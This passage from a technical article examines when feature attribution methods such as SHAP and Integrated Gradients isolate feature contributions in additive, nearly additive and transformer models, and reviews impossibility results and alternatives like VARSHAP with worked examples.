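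If a method doesn't isolate a feature's contribution, the leakage described earlier can keep a plot of the feature's scores against its values from forming a curve. In the paper's example, $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ with standard normal features that have a correlation of 0.8, feature 1 gets a score of 1 at $(1, 1)$ and 1.8 at $(1, -1)$, so the plot has two different points above $x_1 = 1$.

Bordt and von Luxburg tested whether recovery also works with standard software by training a generalized additive model on a travel dataset and running KernelSHAP with its default settings. The scores for the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on the model's curve, a step function, whereas a gradient would have been zero on every step. They conclude that Shapley values depend on the coordinates of the input but not on how the model behaves near it, contrary to the common view that they are a local approximation.

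R-bloggers' *SHAP Values of Additive Models* runs a similar test on strongly correlated features: a number $x_1$, its logarithm, and an indicator of whether $x_1$ exceeds 0.7. The models are a linear regression with polynomial terms and a set of boosted trees with one split each, which makes their sum additive. In the Python version, three ways to compute SHAP agree to within $10^{-12}$ for each model. According to the post, small differences can appear with about ten or more features, because exact computation becomes too slow, or when the algorithms use different background data.

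The test also shows that the plot describes the fitted model, including its errors, rather than the formula that generated the data. That formula adds 1 when the indicator is true. The regression in the R version learned a coefficient of only 0.68 because its polynomials couldn't quite reproduce the rest of the formula, and the indicator's SHAP scores for true and false differ by exactly 0.68.

For a complete method, such plots can also reveal whether a model is additive. If every feature's score depends only on that feature's value, completeness gives

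$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)] + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \Phi(f, \mu, x)_j ,$$

which is a sum of single-feature functions. Conversely, if marginal SHAP gives different scores to inputs with the same $x_j$, the model must contain an interaction, provided that the scores are exact. R-bloggers recommends showing students the plots of an additive model and a black-box model side by side, so that they can see the scatter that interactions cause. In practice an analyst can only check the inputs in the plot, and sampling error causes some scatter too.

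### Additive log-odds and non-additive probabilities

In the earlier example of a model that is additive in its log-odds but not in its probabilities, we can isolate each feature's contribution to the log-odds but not to the probability. Let the log-odds be $x_1 + x_2$, with an input of $(2, 2)$ and a reference point of $(0, 0)$. If we explain the log-odds, each feature scores 2, whatever the value of the other. A score of 2 means that the feature multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

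If we explain the probability instead, the value function is

$$v(\varnothing) = 0.500, \quad v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 0.881, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = 0.982,$$

and the Shapley formula gives each feature

$$\tfrac12\big[(0.881 - 0.500) + (0.982 - 0.881)\big] = 0.241 .$$

In a model whose log-odds are just $x_1$, feature 1 would score 0.381. The score of 0.241 doesn't violate linearity for additive models, because the probability isn't additive and so the definition doesn't apply to it.

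The score of feature 1 also changes when feature 2 changes. With $x_1$ fixed at 2, the score is 0.42 for $x_2 = -1$, 0.24 for $x_2 = 2$ and 0.19 for $x_2 = 10$. Feature 1 can't raise the probability much further when feature 2 has already made the outcome almost certain.

The missing 0.14 is half of an interaction. Changing one feature from its reference value raises the probability by 0.381. Two such rises would take it to 1.262, but changing both features only takes it to 0.982, so the interaction is −0.280. Bordt and von Luxburg show that Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the features involved, so each feature gets $0.381 - 0.140 = 0.241$.

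Any sufficiently curved function of a sum has the same effect. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, give the example of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, which equals the sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If each feature can be −1 or 1, the rectangle test gives $2 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 2$, so the function is not additive. It is additive if neither feature can be negative, because the ReLU then leaves every sum unchanged. For classifiers with several classes, Tsang and colleagues explain a class's *logit*, its score before the conversion to probabilities. This avoids interactions that arise only from the conversion.

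They also extend isolation from single features to groups. If a model is a sum of functions of separate groups, as in $x_1 x_2 + x_3$, they require each group to get the value of its own function, here $x_1 x_2$ and $x_3$. Their method sets a group's features to their actual values, keeps all others at a baseline and records the change in output. This satisfies the requirement if every group's function is zero at the baseline. For the probability in our example, features 1 and 2 would form one group with a score of 0.482. This avoids dividing the interaction arbitrarily, but we no longer learn anything about the features separately.

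### Nearly additive models

Few trained models are exactly additive, but some come close. Suppose that

$$f(x) = a_1(x_1) + \dots + a_p(x_p) + r(x),$$

where the *remainder* $r$ contains whatever the single-feature functions miss. Marginal SHAP is linear in the model, so the score of feature $j$ is the score from the additive part plus the score from $r$. The second of these is a weighted average of differences between two values of $r$, and no such difference can exceed twice the largest absolute value of $r$. Therefore

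$$\Big|\,\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j - \big(a_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[a_j(X_j)]\big)\Big| \le 2 \max |r| .$$

If a bank's model never deviates from an additive one by more than half a percentage point of predicted risk, each SHAP score is within one point of the score that the feature's own function would get. A one-point error matters little for a score of 12 points, but a score of 0.3 might have the wrong sign. Isolation also holds approximately. If $r$ is the model's deviation from the additive one, changing the other features' values can move a score by at most $4\max|r|$, because the scores before and after the change are both within $2\max|r|$ of the score from the feature's own function.

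Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a bound for the whole list of scores. For any two models $f$ and $f'$ and marginal replacement,

$$\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{p} \big(\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j - \Phi(f', \mu, x)_j\big)^2} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{p}\,\max|f - f'| .$$

If $f'$ is the additive part of $f$, the right side is $2\sqrt{p}\,\max|r|$. The bound also covers single-feature occlusion and the Banzhaf value. Lin and colleagues had a different use in mind: guaranteeing that scores remain similar when a developer compresses a model slightly. They call their bounds conservative, and the probability example is consistent with that. If the additive part in that example is 0.5 plus 0.381 for each feature that changes, the remainder is −0.280 at $(2, 2)$ and zero at the other three points that SHAP evaluates. Our bound allows a deviation of 0.56 per feature,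 but the actual deviation is 0.14.

No such bound exists for the gradient or for Integrated Gradients, because a tiny remainder can have a steep slope. For example, let

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.01 \sin\big(1000\,(x_1 - x_2)\big)$$

with input $(1, 1)$ and reference point $(0, 0)$. The remainder never exceeds 0.01, and it is zero along the whole line from the reference point to the input. But its slope on that line is 10 in the direction of $x_1$ and −10 in the direction of $x_2$. Integrated Gradients therefore gives the features scores of 11 and −9, while marginal SHAP gives 1.008 and 0.992. Both methods are complete and linear, and on $x_1 + x_2$ alone both give 1 and 1.

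So methods that agree on additive models may disagree on models that are practically indistinguishable from them. Real networks are rarely as jagged as this example, but extending conclusions from additive to nearly additive models is much better justified with SHAP than with Integrated Gradients.

### Transformers

Most language models are *transformers*, and it is doubtful that these can be treated as additive even as a starting point. A transformer splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. Its *attention* mechanism repeatedly combines these lists into weighted averages. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can't give every token a weight and add the weights up.

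The proof compares texts that repeat one token, such as "perfect" and "perfect perfect". With $k$ copies, all tokens have the same list of numbers $v$, and attention gives each of them the weight $1/k$. The weighted average is

$$\frac1k v + \dots + \frac1k v = v ,$$

whatever the number of copies. All later calculations start from the same numbers and therefore produce the same output. In an additive model, by contrast, each further copy adds its weight to the output. Both can be true only if the weight of every token after the first position is zero. The output must then be constant or depend on the first token alone.

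Adding more layers does not help. If all tokens enter a layer with identical lists that don't depend on the length of the text, they also leave it with identical lists that don't depend on the length. The argument also covers models such as GPT-2, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because the attention weights still add up to 1.

The proof omits *positional embeddings*, the numbers that encode each token's position in a real transformer. With them, a transformer could in principle detect the length of the text and correct for it. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size can't learn this correction for all possible texts, and they tested this experimentally. They generated texts of about 15 words from a ten-word vocabulary, gave each word a fixed weight between −1.5 and 1.5, and used the sum of the weights as the log-odds of a positive label.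 They then trained unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on these texts. Repeating the word "perfect" should have raised the log-odds steadily, but the transformers' outputs hardly changed. Simple fully connected networks learned the steady rise with some error.

This doesn't put transformers entirely beyond the reach of the definition. The theorem concerns texts of varying length, whereas an additive model in the definition has a fixed number of features. At a fixed length, a transformer can be additive. Leemann and colleagues show that transformers can represent the function

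$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_k e^{s(t_k)}},$$

which gives each token $t_i$ a value $v(t_i)$ and an importance $s(t_i)$. If all importances are equal, $F$ is the average of the values. For texts of exactly ten tokens, this is an additive model with sub-models $v(t_i)/10$.

Whether linearity applies then depends on how the attribution method removes tokens. Take a two-token text with values 3 and 1, whose average is 2. If the method replaces a token with a placeholder of value 0, the length stays the same, the model is additive and marginal SHAP gives the tokens 1.5 and 0.5. If the method deletes the token instead, the remaining one determines the whole average. Counting the output for an empty text as 0, the Shapley scores are

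$$\tfrac12\big[3 + (2 - 1)\big] = 2 \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac12\big[1 + (2 - 3)\big] = 0 .$$

The second token gets no credit because it raises the output when it is alone and lowers the output by the same amount when it is added to the first token.

Leemann and colleagues conclude that one score per token is not enough. They propose explaining transformers with $F$, which they call SLALOM, and reporting both the value and the importance of each token. When they removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews, SLALOM predicted the model's new output with up to 70% less error than the next best method. But when they used single scores to choose which words to delete, SHAP did as well on average as the best scores derived from SLALOM. A single score per token can therefore identify influential words, even though adding up such scores predicts the output less accurately.

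If the method replaces tokens with placeholders, the bound for nearly additive models still applies to a particular text. The method evaluates only versions of that text with some tokens replaced, so the remainder matters only on those versions. A transformer could be close to additive on them even if it is far from additive over all texts. An analyst can test this by fitting an additive model to the transformer's outputs on those versions.

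## What complete and linear methods fail to reveal about a model

Even when a score isolates a feature's contribution, an analyst may not be able to use it to predict the model's behaviour. Suppose a rejected loan applicant has a SHAP score of −6 for savings and wants to know whether saving more would help. Bilodeau and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) prove that if a method is complete and linear for additive models, using its scores to answer such a question can be no better than random guessing. Their theorem covers marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

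### Inference from scores as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat any conclusion that an analyst draws from attribution scores as a statistical test. There are two hypotheses about the model, for example:

- $H_0$: a small increase in feature $j$ lowers the output at $x$.
- $H_1$: a small increase in feature $j$ raises the output at $x$.

A test $h$ takes the scores and returns the probability with which the analyst decides for $H_1$. One simple test decides for $H_1$ whenever the score of feature $j$ is positive. The analyst doesn't know which model in the class produced the scores, so the quality of a test depends on its worst case:

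$$\mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_1} h\big(\Phi(f, \mu, x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_0} \Big[1 - h\big(\Phi(f, \mu, x)\big)\Big].$$

*Sensitivity* is the lowest probability of a correct decision among models for which $H_1$ is true, and *specificity* is the same for $H_0$. A perfect test has a value of 1 for both. An analyst who ignores the scores and decides for $H_1$ with probability $c$ achieves a sensitivity of $c$ and a specificity of $1 - c$. According to the theorem, no test based on the scores of a complete and linear method can beat this:

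$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h).$$

A test that correctly classifies every model in $H_1$ at least 90% of the time must misclassify some models in $H_0$ at least 90% of the time.

The theorem assumes that the hypotheses concern only the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood of $x$, and that some of the reference distribution lies outside this neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine a given behaviour near $x$ with many different behaviours further away, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

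The loan applicant's question is an example of *algorithmic recourse*, the search for changes that would improve a decision. The theorem also applies to tests for *spurious features*, in which an analyst checks whether a model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

### A worked example with one feature

Take a single feature with a baseline distribution that is uniform on $(-1, 1)$, and the input $x = 0$. As shown earlier, a complete method gives a one-feature model the score

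$$f(0) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)] = -\tfrac12 \int_{-1}^{1} f(t)\,dt$$

whenever $f(0) = 0$. The models $f(t) = t$ and $f(t) = -t$ both score 0, although a small increase in the feature raises the output of one and lowers that of the other.

One might hope that this happens only because 0 is the average of the feature. But we can give either model any score we like by changing it away from the input. Keep $f(t) = t$ up to $t = 0.1$, and let the model continue from there with slope $m$:

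$$f(t) = \begin{cases} t & t \le 0.1, \\ 0.1 + m\,(t - 0.1) & t > 0.1. \end{cases}$$

The integral from −1 to 0.1 is −0.495, and the integral from 0.1 to 1 is $0.09 + 0.405m$. The score is therefore

$$-\tfrac12\,(-0.495 + 0.09 + 0.405m) = 0.2025\,(1 - m).$$

The score is 0 for the original line ($m = 1$) and 1 for $m = -3.94$, even though the outputs within 0.1 of the input are the same in both cases.

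The same change to $-t$ gives a score of $-0.2025\,(1 + m)$, which is 1 for $m = -5.94$. Two models now have a score of 1, one rising and one falling at the input. Since a test depends only on the score, it returns $H_1$ with the same probability $q$ for both models. Its sensitivity is at most $q$ and its specificity at most $1 - q$, which proves the theorem for this example.

Tests for spurious features fail in the same way. A feature also scores 1 under a model that is 0 up to $t = 0.1$ and then falls with slope −4.94, although small changes in the feature near the input being explained don't affect the output. Under the model $f(t) = t$, the feature scores 0 even though changing it always changes the output. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show that a feature is unused, even though the dummy property guarantees that unused features score 0.

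### Why additive models are enough for the proof

We can extend this pair to models with many features by adding the same sub-models for the other features to both one-feature models. By linearity, the other features then have the same scores in both models, so even a test that uses the whole list of scores can't distinguish the two models. The score of feature $j$ is $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$ by completeness and linearity, and we can adjust it by changing $f_j$ far from $x_j$.

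The two models in this pair are additive, so the proof doesn't depend on how a method divides an interaction. It therefore requires only linearity for additive models, not linearity in the model. For example, the theorem covers both Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP, even though they can give different attributions for $x_1 x_2^2$.

A result about additive models can also apply to neural networks, even though neural networks are rarely additive. Sensitivity and specificity are minima over the whole class of models, so the bound holds for any class that contains one such pair, regardless of its other members.

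### Worst case or typical case?

The theorem takes a minimum over all possible models, which can also be a weakness. Perhaps the bad pairs exist in principle but training never produces them, in which case the methods could still work well in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues reply with experiments and with a calculation on simple polynomials such as $at^n - t$. The case $n = 2$ shows how the score can have the wrong sign. At $t = 0$, with the uniform baseline from above, the slope of $at^2 - t$ is −1 for every $a$, but the score is $-a/3$. When $a$ is negative, the score is positive even though the output falls as $t$ increases. If $a$ is equally likely to be negative or positive, the score has the wrong sign half of the time.

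Attribution scores can mislead even for a single ReLU unit, the standard building block of neural networks. The model $\max(0, t)$ never decreases, and at $t = 0.1$ its slope is 1. Its average output over the uniform baseline is 0.25, so the score is $0.1 - 0.25 = -0.15$. The negative score correctly indicates that the output is below average, but an applicant who read it as advice to lower the feature would be mistaken, because that would lower the output.

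Bilodeau and colleagues tested how well attribution scores reveal the behaviour of trained networks near an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. The problem therefore also occurs in networks that nobody designed to cause it, which is the best answer to the objection that the theorem covers only the worst case. The experiments do not show that the scores are useless for other purposes, such as explaining why a prediction differs from the average.

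More recent evidence is mixed. A *sparse autoencoder* describes a neural network's internal activity in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored such features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and simpler methods, and compared the scores with the effects of intervening on the features. Most associations between scores and effects did not remain significant after statistical correction. Scores for individual inputs did retain some information about the direction of an effect, but averaging the scores over inputs destroyed it. The scores recovered an inserted sentiment signal well above chance but failed to locate deletions.

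In the same experiments, how closely attribution methods agreed with each other did not indicate how closely they matched the causal effects. This is less surprising given the theoretical result that all complete and linear methods give the same scores on additive models, whether or not those scores are relevant to the question being asked.

### How rich does the class have to be?

One could also object that the models in the proof are unnaturally steep. If training keeps networks smooth, perhaps the scores become informative again. We can check this in the one-feature example. Suppose that $f(t) = t$ within a distance $\delta$ of the input, and that the slope elsewhere can take any value between $-L$ and $L$. The score is largest when the output rises as steeply as possible before the neighbourhood and falls as steeply as possible after it, and smallest in the opposite case. This gives the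 range

$$-\frac{L(1-\delta)^2}{2} \;\le\; \text{score} \;\le\; \frac{L(1-\delta)^2}{2}.$$

Models that equal $-t$ near the input have the same range of scores. With $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, both kinds of model can have any score between −0.405 and 0.405 and no others. Limiting the steepness makes the scores smaller but no more informative about the direction.

Restricting the shape of the model does help. If the analyst knows that the model is a straight line $wt + b$ and the input is 0.5, the score is $0.5w$, so the sign of the score shows whether the line rises or falls. This fails when the input is the feature's average value, because every straight line scores 0 there.

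*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) turns this observation into a general framework. It calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could plausibly be. By this standard, SHAP is not informative about decision trees, which many people consider simple. The worked example suggests that this is because adding a split far from the input can change a tree's average output without changing any output near the input.

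The framework also covers methods outside the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, such as the gradient, which is not complete. The gradient distinguishes $t$ from $-t$ at 0, but it is uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because a slope at a single point is compatible with almost any outputs elsewhere. The paper derives conditions under which various explanations become informative and describes these as often stronger than one might expect. This supports the objection in part, since the negative results depend on the class of functions. But defending SHAP this way requires quite a small class, and an analyst with a black-box model seldom knows that the model belongs to one.

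*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) plots a function in two dimensions alongside the scores at every point, and shows that structure near the origin affects scores far away. Integrated Gradients produces artefacts because it follows a single straight path, and SHAP produces patterns parallel to the axes because it switches features from absent to present one at a time. The paper proposes a compromise, Reveal-IG, that partly reduces both effects.

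### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that analysts first define their question and then evaluate the model repeatedly to answer it. For the loan applicant, an analyst would enter slightly higher savings and check whether the predicted risk falls.

In the one-feature example, two evaluations are enough. The difference

$$f(x + 0.1) - f(x - 0.1)$$

is 0.2 for $t$ and −0.2 for $-t$, and the two altered models with a score of 1 give the same values as the lines they came from. The changes further away have no effect, because the analyst never evaluates the model there.

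Harder questions need more evaluations. The difference between two points doesn't show what happens between them, and a question about several features at once requires many combinations, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of features. Trying ten values for each of three features takes 1,000 evaluations, but for twenty features it takes $10^{20}$. Exact Shapley values also become hard to compute as features are added, so this is not a clear advantage for attribution. With the direct approach, the analyst can choose evaluations that fit the question, and for a question about one feature with the others held fixed, the number of evaluations doesn't depend on how many others there are.

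The approach works less well if nobody has a question yet. An engineer who wants a first impression of a model with hundreds of features can't test every possible change. Attribution scores may then help the engineer choose which features to examine, provided the engineer checks those features by changing the inputs.

### VARSHAP as a reply

Gajewski and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason for developing VARSHAP. VARSHAP scores features by variance reduction near $x$ and is linear for additive models if the perturbations are independent. But it is not complete in the sense the theorem requires, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

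To test whether changes far from a patient affect that patient's scores, Gajewski and colleagues invented a medical dataset with two measurements per patient and three groups of 1,000, 5,000 and 5,000 patients. In one version, the outcome is $x_1 + 0.2x_2$ for every patient. In the other, one of the large groups follows a different formula with an interaction. They computed the scores for a patient at $(0, 0)$, the centre of the small group, where the formula is the same in both versions.

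SHAP gave both features positive scores in the first version. In the second, $x_1$'s score rose and $x_2$'s became negative, while the scores from VARSHAP and LIME hardly changed. The results were similar for trained neural networks and for programs that computed the formulas exactly, so errors in training can't explain them. Gajewski and colleagues regard the change in SHAP's scores as an inherent flaw, which it is if the scores are supposed to describe the model near this patient. But scores meant to compare the patient with the population should change when the predictions for most of the population change.

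In the other case study, the outcome is $|x_1 + x_2|$ and a third feature is irrelevant. Near the kink at $x_1 + x_2 = 0$, LIME gave the irrelevant feature a substantial share of the credit, while SHAP and VARSHAP gave it almost none. Gajewski and colleagues attribute this to LIME's assumption that the model is locally linear. Sampling noise probably contributes too. The slopes on the two sides of the kink cancel, so LIME's coefficients for the relevant features are also close to zero, and small random errors are large by comparison.

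Gajewski and colleagues also compared eight configurations of VARSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on datasets of handwritten digits, wine quality and Parkinson's disease. For each dataset, they trained two neural networks and a random forest. They ranked the methods on measures of *faithfulness* (whether changing highly scored features changes the output), *robustness* (whether similar inputs get similar scores) and *complexity* (whether a few features get most of the credit).

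VARSHAP had the best average rank, 3.39 (lower is better), at two of its three perturbation scales, and 3.64 at the third. KernelSHAP had 3.74 when it drew absent values from the data and 4.86 when it replaced them with zero. The three LIME variants ranged from 5.51 to 5.81. The results are less uniform on the individual measures. The table shows each method's best rank across its configurations.

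| Measure | VARSHAP | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation, uniform replacement | 2.50 | **2.13** | 6.38 |
| Faithfulness estimate, uniform replacement | 2.50 | **2.13** | 6.63 |
| Monotonicity correlation, uniform replacement | 2.50 | **2.00** | 5.63 |
| Faithfulness correlation, black replacement | 4.75 | 3.75 | **3.13** |
| Faithfulness estimate, black replacement | 4.50 | 3.88 | **3.00** |
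| Monotonicity correlation, black replacement | 4.75 | 4.00 | **3.13** |
| Local Lipschitz estimate (robustness) | **2.00** | 4.14 | 6.71 |
| Maximum sensitivity (robustness) | **1.71** | 2.29 | 6.43 |
| Relative input stability (robustness) | 5.86 | 2.86 | **2.71** |
| Sparseness (complexity) | **1.78** | 4.11 | 6.33 |
| Complexity | **1.89** | 4.11 | 6.56 |
| Effective complexity | **2.11** | 3.22 | 4.78 |

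VARSHAP does not rank first on any of the six faithfulness measures. Gajewski and colleagues write that it leads in monotonicity correlation, but in their own results KernelSHAP is ahead, with a rank of 2.00 against 2.50. The faithfulness results depend heavily on how the test replaces a feature's value. KernelSHAP with data sampling is the best method for faithfulness correlation when the replacement values are uniform random draws, but the worst of all eight configurations, with a rank of 6.63, when they are black pixels or the equivalent.

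VARSHAP leads mainly because of its scores on robustness and complexity. Part of its advantage in complexity is built into the method, because variance scales with the square of a coefficient. In a linear model with coefficients 3 and 1, equal perturbation variances and both features one unit above average, SHAP gives the features 75% and 25% of the total, while VARSHAP gives them 90% and 10%. VARSHAP's scores are more concentrated, although the model is the same. Selbæk and Hammer found that measures that favour simple explanations can also give good scores to damaged ones, so an average rank that includes such measures is weak evidence that VARSHAP describes models better.

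VARSHAP also leaves the applicant's question about direction unanswered, because a variance has no sign. In the one-feature example, the functions $t$ and $-t$ get the same score, the variance of the perturbations, whatever the perturbations' scale.

VARSHAP is better at detecting whether a model uses a feature near $x$. If the perturbations are small, a model that is flat there scores almost zero, whereas the model $t$ does not. But the perturbations have to be small compared with the neighbourhood of interest, or the model's behaviour outside it will affect the score. For example, suppose a model follows $t$ up to 0.1 and then falls with slope −3.94. With a perturbation standard deviation of 0.03, it scores 0.0009 at the input 0, the same as $t$. With a standard deviation of 0.3, more than a third of the draws lie beyond 0.1, and it scores 0.24 compared with 0.09 for $t$.

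### Criticism of the axioms

If completeness and linearity together lead to uninformative scores, one of them may be the wrong requirement. Taimeskhanov and Garreau drop completeness and the dummy property and require only that attributions be linear in the model.

Their main argument concerns smooth models on the unit cube and a single reference point $x'$. Pick any point $x_0$ and write the model as its linear approximation at $x_0$ plus a remainder $R_{x_0}$. Completeness, the dummy property and linearity in the model determine the score of the linear part, which leaves

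$$\Phi(f, x) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \Phi(R_{x_0}, x),$$

where $\odot$ means that we multiply feature by feature. If a small change in the model can change the scores only by a limited amount, the length of the last term is at most $L_x\,p\,M/2$. Here $M$ is the model's greatest curvature on the cube, and $L_x$ measures how strongly the scores at $x$ react to a change in the model.

For nearly linear models, every complete and linear method resembles *Gradient × Input*, which multiplies the model's slope for each feature by that feature's value. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that all such methods may share its known faults, such as a tendency to highlight edges in images regardless of what the classifier has learned.

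The resemblance is weak for curved models. For $f(t) = t^2$ at $t = 1$ with reference point 0, a complete method gives a score of 1. The first term of the formula is 0, 1 or 2, depending on whether $x_0$ is 0, $\tfrac12$ or 1, so it barely constrains the score. This weakness also explains why the result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, in which the score has no connection with the slope at the input. The models in that proof have kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose covering ReLU networks, which also have kinks, by smoothing them slightly. But the curvature at a kink increases as the smoothing decreases, so the bound grows without limit.

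They also report that attempts to make the dummy property local lead to contradictions. In the worked example, the flat model is 0 up to $t = 0.1$ and falls afterwards, so a local version of the property would require a score of 0 at the input 0, but completeness requires a score of 1.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau start from very simple models, which return 1 inside a box and 0 outside, rather than from axioms. For two features and the box $(a, b] \times (c, d]$, they give feature 1 a score of $d - c$ if $x_1$ lies between $a$ and $b$, and 0 otherwise. If $(c, d]$ is wide, the condition on feature 2 is easy to meet, so most of the credit should go to feature 1. Weighted sums of these box models can approximate any continuous model, whose scores then follow from linearity in the model. This choice of scores gives the uncentred partial dependence discussed earlier.

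Dropping completeness in this way does not solve the problem of direction. For a one-feature model, partial dependence is the output, which is 0 at the input 0 for both $t$ and $-t$. Other choices within the same framework do solve it, such as the difference between the outputs at $x_j + 0.1$ and $x_j - 0.1$ with the other features fixed. This difference is linear in the model and has the dummy property. For additive models it equals $f_j(x_j + 0.1) - f_j(x_j - 0.1)$, so it is linear in that sense too. It lacks only completeness. In the one-feature example, then, the problem comes from completeness rather than from linearity by itself, because completeness forces the score to include the average output over a population that may be far from the input.

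### Questions about the data or about other models

Some critics object to attribution scores even when the scores describe the function correctly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* focuses on *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model remove noise from other features. Suppose a model calculates a parcel's weight by subtracting the tray's weight from the scale reading. If the tray is chosen without regard to the parcel, the two weights have no statistical association. Yet any complete and linear method gives the tray's weight a nonzero score whenever the tray is heavier or lighter than average. The paper lists SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and the gradient among the methods that assign importance to suppressors.

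This result is right for someone debugging the scale, because a wrong tray weight would produce a wrong prediction. But it would mislead a scientist who took a high score as evidence that a measurement is related to a disease. Linearity for additive models makes that inference unsafe because its definition does not include the target.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns a different limit, which arises when an analyst compares several models of the same data. It proves that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful to the models, stable from one model to another and complete, where *complete* means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores have a certain sum. The proof needs only the *Rashomon property*, which holds when equally good models rely on different features. For example, if two features always have the same value, one training run may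 produce the model $x_1$ and another the model $x_2$. A complete and linear method ranks the features correctly for each model at any input where their value differs from the average, so the ranking reverses if the bank retrains and gets the other model.
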